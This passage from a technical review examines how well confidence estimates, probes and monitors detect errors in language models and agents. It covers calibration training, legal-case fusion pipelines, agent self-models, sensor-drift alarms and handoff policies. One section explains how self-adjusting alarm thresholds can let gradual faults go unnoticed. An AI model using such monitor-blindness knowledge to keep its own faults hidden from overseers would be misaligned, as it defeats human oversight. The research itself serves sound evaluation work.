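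None of the methods detected errors very well. The most complicated ones did little better than SFHS-Conv, which suggests that the summaries of the activations for each stretch may not contain much more information about mistakes. A method's cutoff also mattered a great deal. ETTIN had the highest AUROC but classified only 29% of wrong answers as wrong, compared with 52% for GNN-CD. Calibration also depended on the subject. On one set of medical questions, nearly all the methods had almost flat reliability curves, meaning accuracy hardly rose with confidence.

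The benchmark left out agreement between repeated answers because generating several long chains of reasoning for every question would have taken too much computation. In earlier work collected by Yona and colleagues, a version of this method that groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Those tasks were mostly factual questions, so the figure doesn't show that agreement would beat ETTIN's 0.672 on long reasoning problems.

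### Planted errors and final answers

Probes have done far better at a related task, detecting a mistake that researchers have planted in the model's earlier work. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They then replaced the answer to one step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1, multiplying by 10 or using the wrong unit, and asked the model to continue. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

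A probe distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC of at least 0.985 in every model. The best measure based on token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69 across models. The probe also worked on problems that were not used in training and on types of error missing from its training data, where its AUROC stayed above 0.91. It therefore did not rely only on memorised problems or familiar kinds of wrong number.

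The same probe did about as well as chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. The two results are compatible because the probe gives practically every altered problem a high score, so its scores differ too little to separate the problems the model will recover from and those it won't.

The near-chance result rules out a strong relationship between probe scores and failure more confidently than a weak one, because the test could record few failures. Goel and colleagues counted a failure only when the model got the original problem right and the altered one wrong. Without extended reasoning, the models solved 23% to 31% of the original problems, so at most about three in ten altered problems could count.

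When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models gave one of two extreme values, and answers with high and low scores were wrong about equally often. When they didn't ask, the models without extended reasoning never expressed doubt. Stated confidence therefore did not reveal either the planted errors or the wrong final answers.

Acting on the probe's alarms had mixed results. One policy regenerated the altered step, which reduced the share of problems that raised an alarm from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%. But it made right answers wrong almost as often as it corrected wrong ones. Another policy generated several continuations and kept the one the probe scored as least like an error. On Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected four answers and made none wrong, but four changed answers are too few to show that the policy is safe.

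The high AUROCs are good evidence that activations can contain information about errors that is missing from token probabilities. But they measure how well the probe detects mistakes that someone else planted in the prompt. A developer who wants to find the model's own wrong answers needs to test the probe on those.

### A legal pipeline that made GPT-5.5 worse

Combining several mathematical tools can also make a reasonably good confidence estimate worse. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to read the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and estimate the probability that the court had found a violation. The test contained 100 cases with a violation and 100 without. Each model also scored every paragraph, and a *fusion pipeline* combined these scores into a new probability for the case.

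GPT-5.5's AUROC was 0.851 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.90) when it judged the whole case directly and 0.783 (0.72 to 0.84) after fusion. This AUROC measures skill at the first-order task, separating cases with a violation from cases without one, rather than separating right answers from wrong ones. The intervals overlap, and Opus's AUROC fell only from 0.830 to 0.816, so the study gives better evidence that fusion failed to help than that it made the ranking worse.

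Calibration worsened much more clearly. GPT-5.5's ECE rose from 0.205 to 0.463 and its Brier score from 0.207 to 0.453, and Opus's scores worsened by similar amounts. A plain average of GPT-5.5's paragraph scores had an ECE of 0.125, so the problem was how the pipeline combined the scores.

Part of the pipeline treats each paragraph as independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule. It starts from the odds of a violation in the training cases, then multiplies by a ratio for each paragraph:

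odds for the case = prior odds × Π (odds from paragraph score / prior odds).

The court had found a violation in 89.8% of the training cases, so the prior odds were 8.8 to 1. A paragraph with a score of 0.70 has odds of only 2.3 to 1. Its ratio to the prior odds is about 0.27, so it counts as strong evidence *against* a violation. In one case that Saka describes, the court had found a violation and the nine paragraph scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.97, with an average of 0.79, but the formula combined them into a 0.12 probability of a violation.

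Saka attributes the miscalibration to the high training base rate pulling probabilities toward the majority class. For long cases, the formula seems to push probabilities the other way, because it multiplies by the prior odds once but divides by them once for every paragraph. Consistent with this, Saka also reports that the unadjusted formula gave 96% of cases a probability of 0.000.

Another component of the pipeline used Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that can leave some weight uncommitted to either answer. In a test on 1,000 cases, using scores from a simple word-frequency model, this component had an AUROC of 0.541 and was wrong about three-quarters of the time when it committed to an answer. Saka removed it before testing whether the pipeline could identify which cases needed a human lawyer.

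That test used *conformal prediction*, which gives each case a set of possible answers, with the sets constructed to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, here 90%. If the set contained one answer, the system decided the case automatically, and if it contained both, a lawyer reviewed it. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

| | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 with fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided automatically | 59% | 22% |
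| Potential errors sent to review | 68% | 87% |
| Errors that escaped review, as a share of all cases | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Errors as a share of automatic decisions | 12% | 20% |

Saka concludes that fusion made the system safer because fewer errors went undetected. But the system decided far fewer cases itself, and a larger share of those decisions were wrong. Fusion sent 78% of cases to review and caught 87% of potential errors, only 9 percentage points more than sending the same share at random would catch.

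For each 1,000 cases, GPT-5.5 alone requires 407 reviews and misses 73 errors, while the fusion version requires 784 reviews and misses 43. If lawyers correct every error they review, fusion is cheaper than GPT-5.5 alone only when a missed error costs more than about 13 times as much as a review. But reviewing every case is cheaper than fusion once a missed error costs more than about five times as much as a review, so fusion is never the cheapest option at this setting. The figures for Opus lead to the same conclusion.

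A redesigned version, which recalibrated the scores and used a separate threshold for each predicted outcome, did better. The thresholds were chosen to keep errors among automatic decisions below a stated limit. On the full set of 1,000 cases, using scores based on word frequencies, it decided 14% of cases automatically with 96.8% accuracy, and only 0.5% of all cases were errors that escaped review. If a missed error is counted as equal to ten reviews, the system's total would be equivalent to about 910 reviews, compared with 1,000 for reviewing everything. However, for cases without a violation, which made up only about 10% of the total, the system exceeded its error limit in 46% of random divisions of the data.

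### Training on squared error

Developers can reward a model during training for stating its confidence accurately, instead of correcting that confidence afterwards. Reasoning models usually receive a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is q whatever confidence the model states. This reward therefore gives the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

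Sarfati and colleagues describe a method by Damani and colleagues, called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, that adds a Brier term to this reward. The model gives both an answer and a confidence, p. If the two terms have equal weight, the reward is

y − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is

q − [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²] = q² − (p − q)².

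The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence p equal to q, the probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then q², which is 0.81 when q is 0.9 and only 0.25 when q is 0.5, so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be correct. Squared error alone would not provide this incentive for accuracy, since a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of 0, which earn nothing under the combined reward.

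A rising reward doesn't show whether calibration or discrimination has improved. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states a confidence of 1 has a Brier score of 0.4. If it learns to state 0.6 every time, its score falls to 0.24. It has made 40% of the possible improvement without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Training for accuracy and training for calibration can also pull the model's weights in different directions. According to Sarfati and colleagues, a later method, DCPO, addresses this problem by training the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately.

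*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) trained self-assessment without a Brier term. The model attempts each problem several times, and the method checks the answers automatically. It then trains the model to reproduce its correct solutions and to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given solution is right. An older method, STaR, trains only on the correct solutions, so the model never practises recognising wrong ones. Yeom and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The table shows the results on a standard set of mathematics problems before and after three rounds of training.

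| Model | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 0.525 → 0.573 | 0.841 → 0.871 | 0.740 → 0.800 |
| Llama-3 3B | 0.555 → 0.568 | 0.376 → 0.108 | 0.216 → 0.097 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.544 → 0.595 | 0.496 → 0.415 | 0.368 → 0.298 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.408 → 0.637 | 0.101 → 0.297 | 0.255 → 0.323 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.676 → 0.835 | 0.093 → 0.137 | 0.232 → 0.193 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.727 → 0.797 | 0.196 → 0.131 | 0.259 → 0.206 |

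Discrimination improved in all six models, but calibration improved in only three. The Brier score combines the two, so it doesn't show which one changed. Llama-3 3B's Brier score fell by more than half, almost entirely because the model became less overconfident. The trained model solved only 8.6% of the problems, so a constant forecast of 0.086 would have scored 0.078, better than the model's 0.097. Qwen-3 4B's Brier score improved because its confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though its calibration got slightly worse. In Qwen-3 1.7B, AUROC rose from below chance to 0.637, but calibration worsened so much that the Brier score also worsened.

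The gains in discrimination also carried over to new questions better than the gains in calibration did. On GSM8K, a set of easier arithmetic problems not used in training, AUROC rose in five models and stayed the same in the sixth, while ECE again improved in three and worsened in three. Qwen-3 1.7B got 79% of these problems right but had an ECE of 0.671. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than 0.21 when accuracy is 0.79. This is probably because the model learned to judge itself on harder problems, where it was right less than half the time.

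Yeom and colleagues suggest that training on "yes" and "no" teaches a model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones without directly training the probabilities. This can't be the whole explanation for the miscalibration, because the usual training loss for such labels, the logarithmic score, is strictly proper and so rewards accurate probabilities, at least on questions like those in training. Differences between the training attempts and the test answers probably account for some of it.

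Applying temperature scaling afterwards reduced Qwen-3 1.7B's ECE on the original mathematics problems from 0.297 to 0.079, but Llama-3 1B's ECE was still 0.532. When a model has only two possible replies, changing the temperature moves its confidence toward or away from 0.5 but never across it. A model that outputs "yes" for nearly everything and is right 3% of the time needs a correction that can also shift its confidence below 0.5.

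### Which property should come first?

These results bear on a dispute about what developers should try to improve. Yona and colleagues prioritise discrimination. They argue that language models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising what they don't know. Calibration can't solve this problem, because knowing that 25% of answers are wrong doesn't show which ones to withhold.

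In their simulation, described earlier, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. They drew the confidences of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions and recalibrated them almost perfectly, so only the overlap could cause this loss. The AUROC was 0.71, similar to many published results for factual questions. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached 0.95.

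The 5% is wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. After the cut, the model answers about 36% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so about 12% of the answers a user sees are wrong. With the same two distributions, lowering that figure to 5% would mean discarding far more of the right answers, about 97%.

The exact losses depend on the shape of the distributions as well as on AUROC, so they don't apply to every model with an AUROC of 0.71. Yona and colleagues warn against relying on AUROC alone and recommend plotting the share of questions answered correctly against the share answered wrongly. They also point to a test of short factual questions, on which no leading model combined few errors with few refusals. That is weaker evidence of poor discrimination because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same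 zero as a wrong answer, so developers have an incentive to make models guess even when their confidence is low.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense put calibration first. Their case is strongest for users who have no checked answers to compare with a model's stated confidence, such as someone who asks a chatbot one medical question and has to rely on its "90% sure". The same problem arises when a program acts whenever confidence exceeds a fixed threshold, or when it combines answers from several models, since an overconfident model will have too much influence on the combined answer. Calibration also gets worse during the training that turns a basic language model into a chat assistant, and developers who don't measure it may not notice.

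Part of their argument is about discrimination rather than calibration. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time and say that the better-calibrated one is more useful because its confidence flags the errors. But monitor A is perfectly calibrated at 90% and flags no errors, and they acknowledge elsewhere that a constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated. They also say that miscalibrated confidence makes researchers choose the wrong examples for further training. But if the researchers take the thousand least confident examples, only the order of the confidences affects which ones they choose.

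Yona and colleagues' own solution also needs more than discrimination. Because withholding doubtful answers makes a model much less useful, they want models to give these answers with warnings such as "I think" or "I'm not certain". They would judge each warning by whether it matches the model's internal confidence, measured by agreement between repeated answers. But a model that consistently repeats the same wrong answer without a warning meets this standard. Readers can tell from a warning how likely an answer is to be right only if the internal confidence is also calibrated.

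The practical disagreement is about how easily users can correct miscalibration. The earlier cost example showed that a small sample of checked answers can turn badly calibrated but well-ordered confidence into a useful guide. This favours Yona and colleagues, because relabelling confidence levels cannot separate right and wrong answers that have the same confidence. But the correction must remain valid when the questions change, and someone must check enough answers to make it. Saka's unreliable limit for the rarer outcome and the GSM8K results suggest that neither condition is safe to assume.

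An experiment could settle much of this by comparing several sources of confidence for the same fixed set of answers from one language model. Some sources should have high AUROC and poor calibration, and others the reverse. Researchers would then set a threshold for human review on a new kind of question using no checked answers, then 100, then 1,000, and measure the total cost of reviews and missed errors each time. If the high-AUROC methods already had the lowest total cost with 100 checked answers, discrimination should come first wherever a developer can check that many. If the well-calibrated methods stayed ahead at 1,000, or if each new kind of question required a new correction, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would have the stronger case.

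## Whether self-monitors inside agents detect errors and improve decisions

An agent can act on its monitor's output while it works, without waiting for a person to review its answers. It might explore more when its confidence is low, go back a few steps after an alarm, or pass a task to another program. The monitor is useful only if it detects errors and the agent responds to it well. An agent can predict its own states or surroundings accurately and still miss errors or respond badly to its monitor.

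### An agent that predicts its own state

Xie's agent provides a direct test. It lives in a one-dimensional world of food and predators. It gains 1 point for eating and loses 5 when a predator catches it, after which it reappears at a random position. A danger zone also crosses the world periodically, and the agent loses points whenever the zone passes over it.

The agent has three self-monitoring modules. The first produces the confidence value and also predicts the next state of the agent's recurrent cells. Xie calls the squared error of this prediction "surprise". The second, the temporal self-model, predicts the cells' state five steps ahead. The third estimates how eventful the present moment is and adjusts how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. In the original "add-on" design, the modules' outputs go back to the agent as extra inputs, which it can learn to use or ignore.

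Xie compared this agent with one that had no modules, one that had a larger network instead, one whose modules trained on random targets, and a later design that made the agent's decisions depend on the modules. Some tests used a harder world in which predators alternated between fast and slow, 30% of the food was poisonous, and observations were noisy. The score is the amount of food eaten divided by the number of times a predator caught the agent, averaged over 20 training runs.

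| Agent | Standard world, 10,000 steps | Standard world, 50,000 steps | Harder world, 10,000 steps | Harder world, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on modules | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Modules built into decisions | not run | 1.56 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| No modules | 0.74 | 1.38 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Larger network, no modules | 0.86 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.18 |
| Modules with random targets | 0.85 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

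Agents never scored significantly better with the add-on modules than without them, but scores varied a lot between runs. With 20 runs per condition, a standard test would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about a third of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but not against a modest one.

The self-model's prediction error fell during training, but the confidence hardly changed, with a median standard deviation of 0.0024 within a run. In the run that Xie examined most closely, surprise levelled off within about 200 steps and did not change when predators caught the agent.

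The surprise signal may be flat because the cells change slowly. At their initial settings, the fastest cells replace about a sixth of their state in a typical step, and the slowest replace about 1%. A sudden jump to a new position therefore affects the cells only gradually, and surprise is an average over all of them. As a result, the agent's next internal state can be easy to predict even after an event that is disastrous for the agent.

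To test whether the agent used its confidence, Xie also shifted it by 0.5, about 200 times its typical variation, and recalculated the probability of each action. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, was below 0.00001, so the probability of any one action changed by at most about 0.2 percentage points on average.

The experiment shows that self-prediction error can fall while the monitor has practically no effect on decisions. It doesn't show that the confidence was miscalibrated. Xie measured neither calibration nor AUROC, and without an outcome to predict, a value of 0.47 can't be too high or too low. Testing error detection would require defining a failure, such as being caught within the next 50 steps, training the confidence to predict it, and comparing the confidence with actual failures on new runs.

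### Routing the signals into decisions

In the later design, low confidence increases exploration, high surprise makes the groups of cells exchange information, and the self-model's predictions feed directly into the choice of action. This agent scored 1.08 after 50,000 steps in the harder world, compared with 0.90 for the add-on design. The difference is 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's d) and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

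The new design scored only 0.15 standard deviations higher than the agent without modules (p = 0.67). With so few runs, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. The add-on agent had scored worse than the agent without modules (d = 0.49, p = 0.14), so the new design may mainly have undone some harm. Xie suggests that training the cells to be predictable interfered with training them to choose good actions, but the evidence for any harm is weak.

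Testing each route separately gave scores of 1.04 for the self-model's predictions, 0.96 for confidence and 0.94 for surprise. The self-model's predictions scored highest, although they have the least to do with detecting errors. They give the agent a forecast of its own state, but also double the number of inputs to the part of the network that chooses actions. The larger network without modules scored 1.18, so the extra capacity could explain the gain. Xie proposes checking this by replacing the self-model's predictions with equally many random numbers.

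The confidence route multiplies the agent's reward for exploring by 1.5 minus its average confidence. If confidence stayed near 0.47 in this design too, the multiplier would always be about 1.03 and exploration would hardly change. Xie concludes that monitors should be part of the decision process rather than separate from it. An agent does have to use a signal to benefit from it, but the signal must also be informative, which making decisions depend on it doesn't ensure.

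### Better predictions without better control

Better predictions may not improve an agent's decisions, even when the agent uses them to choose its actions. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a model that predicts the consequences of its actions and uses it to plan. Lambert, Amos and colleagues found in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that more accurate one-step predictions did not always go with better control. They called this *objective mismatch* because the model is trained to predict accurately in the hope of improving control. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys several families of proposed remedies.

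*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why a model with lower mean squared error may not be better for control. An agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, for instance because the model wrongly predicts a high reward there. If the model is inaccurate, the agent may still behave in ways that never expose its mistakes.

An error's effect on a decision can also depend on which quantity is wrong. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the world. Six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six describe distractions, such as an object that moves at random. The researchers added noise to a perfect model's predictions and varied which numbers received it.

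Noise on the distractions alone produced a total squared error of 0.151, and the agent reached the goal in 97% of episodes. When most of the noise fell on the relevant numbers, the total error was 0.152 but the success rate was only 37%. Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25. It was −0.84 for *decision-relevant prediction error*, which averages

Σⱼ wⱼ(ŝⱼ − sⱼ)²

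over the predicted steps, where the weight wⱼ is zero for numbers that don't affect the decision. This is still a mean squared error, so the problem lies in what the average includes and not in the squaring.

Much of the contrast is due to the experiment's design. The planner used only the relevant numbers, so errors in the others could not affect it, and 48 of the 55 models were perfect models with artificial noise. Wang and colleagues also calculated the true weights from an exact solution of the task. When they estimated the weights from a learned model instead, as a developer would have to, the approach did not work well. The right weights also depend on the task. One distraction was a colour that never changed during an episode. When the researchers changed the task so that this colour determined which goal was safe, the ranking of two models reversed.

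Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, studied a more realistic system, which turns camera images into an internal representation and predicts the representation that will follow each action. Its training error is therefore a state-prediction error. To express this error in physical units, they trained a decoder to read positions and angles from representations of real images, then applied it unchanged to the predicted representations.

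On a block-pushing task, one more pass through the training data reduced the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more passes reduced the error by another 11%, but success rose only to 94.7%. Across the 15 versions saved from these five passes in three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

This can't rule out a moderate relationship, because with 15 versions, even if they were independent, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The tests also used only 50 planning problems, too few to reveal small changes in success. But the task did leave room for improvement. For starting positions that were rare in the training data, success was 80.0% at first, 89.2% after one pass and 87.5% after five. In a different task, moving between two rooms, further training reduced the error by 93% and changed success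 by −0.7 percentage points (95% interval −4.2 to 3.1).

From rare starting positions, the system predicted less accurately and its success rate was 18 points lower than from common ones. A monitor might therefore use expected error to identify situations where the agent is likely to fail, even if average error is a poor way to choose between versions of the agent.

Planning can worsen the mismatch between a model's prediction error and how well an action works. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) describes an experiment that took a recorded action and its result, then searched for another action that the model scored as a better match for that result. The search found actions that had lower prediction error but left the system farther from the goal when carried out.

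### A simulator that predicts the size of its errors

Scheinker's monitor checks how closely a simulation run forward and then backward returns to its start. It avoids some of these problems because it learns to predict the error that matters to its user. Researchers can compare its output, unlike the confidence of Xie's agent, with a measurable outcome.

Scheinker tested separately how well the monitor ranked errors and how well it predicted their size. On simulated flows kept out of training, the rank correlation between the round-trip discrepancy and the true error was 0.91 to 0.98 when different flows were compared after the same number of steps. Within a single flow, the correlation averaged 0.69, so the monitor was better at identifying the less reliable simulations than the least reliable moments within one. The predicted size was within a factor of 1.14 of the true error in 68% of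 cases.

A small discrepancy guarantees a small error only under certain conditions. Suppose that each backward step leaves two different states at least μ times as far apart as they were before. Scheinker proves that after i steps

√(true error) ≤ √2 × μ⁻ⁱ × (√(round-trip discrepancy) + δ),

where δ is the error the backward model makes when it starts from the true final states. If μ were 0.9, the factor in front of the bracket would be about 4 after 10 steps and 96 after 40. The guarantee therefore becomes nearly worthless for long simulations unless the backward model preserves differences very well. The measured calibration also got worse at 40 steps and beyond, even though it was close to ideal over all steps together.

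The method worked less well on some other systems. For a turbulent layer of gas, the rank correlation at a fixed number of steps was only 0.11, and the number of steps alone already predicted the error almost as well as possible. On a standard fluid benchmark, the correlations were 0.32 to 0.59, and error ranges based on the discrepancy were slightly less well calibrated than those based on the number of steps. The correlation was higher for videos of faces, at about 0.8. The monitor helps most when simulations of the same length differ greatly in error.

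Scheinker fitted the monitor to simulations separate from the training set. On the fluid benchmark, errors on the training simulations were on average 4.8 times smaller than those on new ones, so a monitor fitted to the training simulations would have greatly underestimated errors on new ones. Scheinker also did not let the monitor change a simulation in progress.

### Prediction error as an alarm for failing sensors

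An agent can also use its prediction error as an alarm. If its model usually predicts the next observation well, a run of large errors may mean that a sensor has failed or the world has changed. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested how well this works when a sensor goes wrong gradually.

Hong trained agents to control four simulated walking or running robots and gave each agent a model trained to minimize the mean squared error of its next-observation predictions. After 300 normal steps, Hong made the robot's velocity readings drift by an additional ε per step. Three kinds of detector compared the prediction error with its values during the normal steps, checking for a higher average, a higher variance or a run of unusually large values.

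As the drift became faster, the detection rate rose sharply from near 0% to near 100%. The threshold for this rise depended on the robot and the detector, but barely on the model's accuracy. For the HalfCheetah robot, enlarging the model's network reduced its mean squared error from 0.254 to 0.145 without noticeably changing the threshold. Hong explains that a more accurate model also has less variable errors, so drift produced about the same signal in the detector, which measured drift relative to that variability. Comparisons between robots also suggest that accuracy has little effect on the threshold, but they are less reliable because the same ε can be a large disturbance for one robot and a small one for another.

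Detection can also come too late. Hopper, a one-legged robot, had the most accurate model of the four, but at a drift of 0.05 per step it fell after 25 steps on average. The detectors needed about 50 steps of data, and none raised an alarm before the fall. Hopper falls in about half of episodes even without drift, so this result is more a warning about fragile machines than an estimate of how often such failures happen.

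No detector flagged a drift that rose and fell in a 100-step cycle. Hong concludes that periodic drift is fundamentally invisible to this kind of monitoring. This goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment used only one cycle length and the linear drifts often grew much larger than the periodic ones. At ε = 0.01, a linear drift reaches 7 after 700 steps, while the periodic one never exceeds 0.01. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because some detectors responded to linear drifts that ended well below 0.5, the maximum of the strongest periodic drift. Hong's explanation, that positive and negative offsets cancel, is also incomplete, because squared errors are never negative and so can't cancel.

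### Alarm thresholds that adjust themselves

Hong's detectors compared errors with a fixed baseline. Many monitors instead adjust their alarm threshold as they run to keep the false alarm rate on target when conditions change. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) shows mathematically that this adjustment can hide a fault.

At each step, the monitor receives a score, such as the size of the latest prediction error, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold q. It then updates the threshold by the rule

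new q = q + η(e − α),

where e is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate and η controls the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.005. One alarm in every ten steps leaves it unchanged.

Adding up these changes over any period gives

number of alarms − α × number of steps = (final q − initial q)/η.

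If the threshold stays within fixed limits, the right-hand side does too, so the long-run alarm rate must approach α whether or not the alarms coincide with faults. A program that ignored the scores and raised alarms at random on 10% of steps would also meet a 10% target.

Suppose a fault suddenly raises every score by 2. The threshold eventually rises by 2 as well, which takes 2/0.05 = 40 extra alarms. The alarm rate then returns to 10% even though the fault is still present. Each of Atarmla's 50 simulated runs produced exactly 40 extra alarms.

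A gradual fault is harder to notice. If the scores rise by c per step, the alarm rate settles at α + c/η. When c = 0.001, the rate is 12%, and it is still 12% after 8,000 steps, when the scores are 8 higher (eight standard deviations in Atarmla's simulations). The gradual fault causes 160 extra alarms over those 8,000 steps, and a sudden jump of 8 would cause the same number in a short burst. The threshold fails to keep up only when c reaches 0.045, and the alarm rate then approaches 100%.

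A second detector could look for the rise from 10% to 12%, but its settings must account for how much the alarm rate normally varies. If alarms were independent, the rate over 800 steps would have a standard deviation of 0.0106, but the threshold adjustments reduce this to 0.0040. Atarmla compared detectors based on these two figures, with settings chosen so that neither gave a false alarm in 40 fault-free runs. When a drift raised the alarm rate from 10% to 11.2%, the detector using 0.0040 caught the fault every time and the one using 0.0106 never did. Some drifts are therefore missed because the detector is badly calibrated, not because they are impossible to detect.

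Other drifts are undetectable from the scores alone. Suppose a monitor must treat any natural drift of up to v per step, upward or downward, as normal. If the natural drift is downward at v and a fault pushes the scores upward at 2v, the scores rise at v, just as they would under a permitted upward drift with no fault. A monitor that keeps its false-alarm rate at α for all permitted drifts therefore detects this fault with probability at most α, however long it runs.

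This is a worst-case result, so additional information can help, such as a second sensor showing that the natural drift is downward. Atarmla presents Hong's missed drifts as an example of the same mechanism, but Hong's detectors did not adjust their thresholds, so the equations do not directly explain those results. Atarmla's own experiments simulate the threshold rule with artificial scores, and no one has yet shown how often such faults go undetected in real agents.

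### Alarms while a language model reasons

A language model can respond to an alarm by deleting part of its reasoning and trying again. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 school mathematics problems. They first examined an alarm based on token probabilities, which adds

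log p + H

at each step, where p is the probability of the token the model chose and H is the entropy of all its options.

The average value of log p is −H by definition, so the expected change in the sum is zero at every step, whether the reasoning is right or wrong. When a model gets stuck repeating itself, p is close to 1 and both terms are close to zero, so the alarm has almost no signal to detect. On artificial sequences, the alarm went off for 63% of the healthy sequences but only 42% of the confident loops.

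The researchers' replacement score combines uncertainty with a direct measure of repetition. Their original settings triggered alarms on more than 90% of solutions. After they reset the baseline using correct solutions, the score showed a modest ability to detect errors. About 60% of the solutions it flagged were failures, compared with 38% of all solutions.

When an alarm went off, the program deleted the latest tokens and let the model continue from there, sometimes after adding a prompt to check the previous step. Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% for a version of the model compressed to use less memory. The program corrected ten answers and made four correct ones wrong, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.18). It also increased the number of tokens by 28%. Ettifouri and colleagues therefore do not claim an improvement, and note that a fair comparison would give the ordinary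 model the same amount of computation.

### Giving language models their own scores

A model may also fail to use its monitor's information when making decisions. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) measured the accuracy of 16 language models on 5,000 questions in eight subject areas and classified an area as weak for a model if its accuracy there was below its own median. The models then received 597 tasks, each with two parts from different areas. Depending on the version of the test, they could answer, use a tool or ask for help.

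The main measure was the *confident failure rate*, the share of parts in weak areas that a model attempted on its own and got wrong. Wang compared four conditions:

| Condition | Average confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about past scores | 0.600 |
| Model receives its own scores | 0.605 |
| Model receives its scores and instructions for using them | 0.514 |
| Separate program decides, using the scores | 0.143 |

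Giving models their scores made no significant difference. Adding instructions did, which fits the earlier finding that models change their answers when warned in the prompt that one answer is risky. The models also had poor self-knowledge to begin with. Their average Brier score was 0.315, worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, and their ECE ranged from 0.083 to 0.526. Wang argues that the main problem is failing to act on self-knowledge, rather than lacking it. The small effect of the scores supports this, but a model can't use a score for a whole subject area to identify which particular answers are wrong.

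The large fall in the last condition is weak evidence about self-monitoring, because a separate program made the decisions using answers that researchers had already checked. The measure also favours this program because it doesn't count handed-off tasks as failures, so a program that handed off every task would score a perfect zero. In the main test, 39% of the program's handoffs were unnecessary, because the model would not have failed those tasks on its own.

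The share of tasks that end with a right answer is a better measure of usefulness. When Wang used a real system to handle the tasks the program passed on, it got 50.2% of them right, and overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%. If that system had been right 80% of the time, the gain would have been 25.1 percentage points instead of 10.2. These figures imply that the program passed on about half of the tasks. It therefore passed on about five tasks for each additional right answer, and would have passed on about two for each with the more accurate system.

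The results may not apply to current models, since all 16 models tested date from 2025 or earlier and most have openly available weights. Wang also compared the program with methods that use a model's confidence in individual answers. When each method handed off 48.4% of the work, the rate of confident failures in weak areas was zero with the program and 30% to 32% with the confidence-based methods. But the program's zero was guaranteed, because it handed off every part in a weak area and the measure counts only failures in those areas. A fair test would count failures in all subject areas and penalize each handoff.
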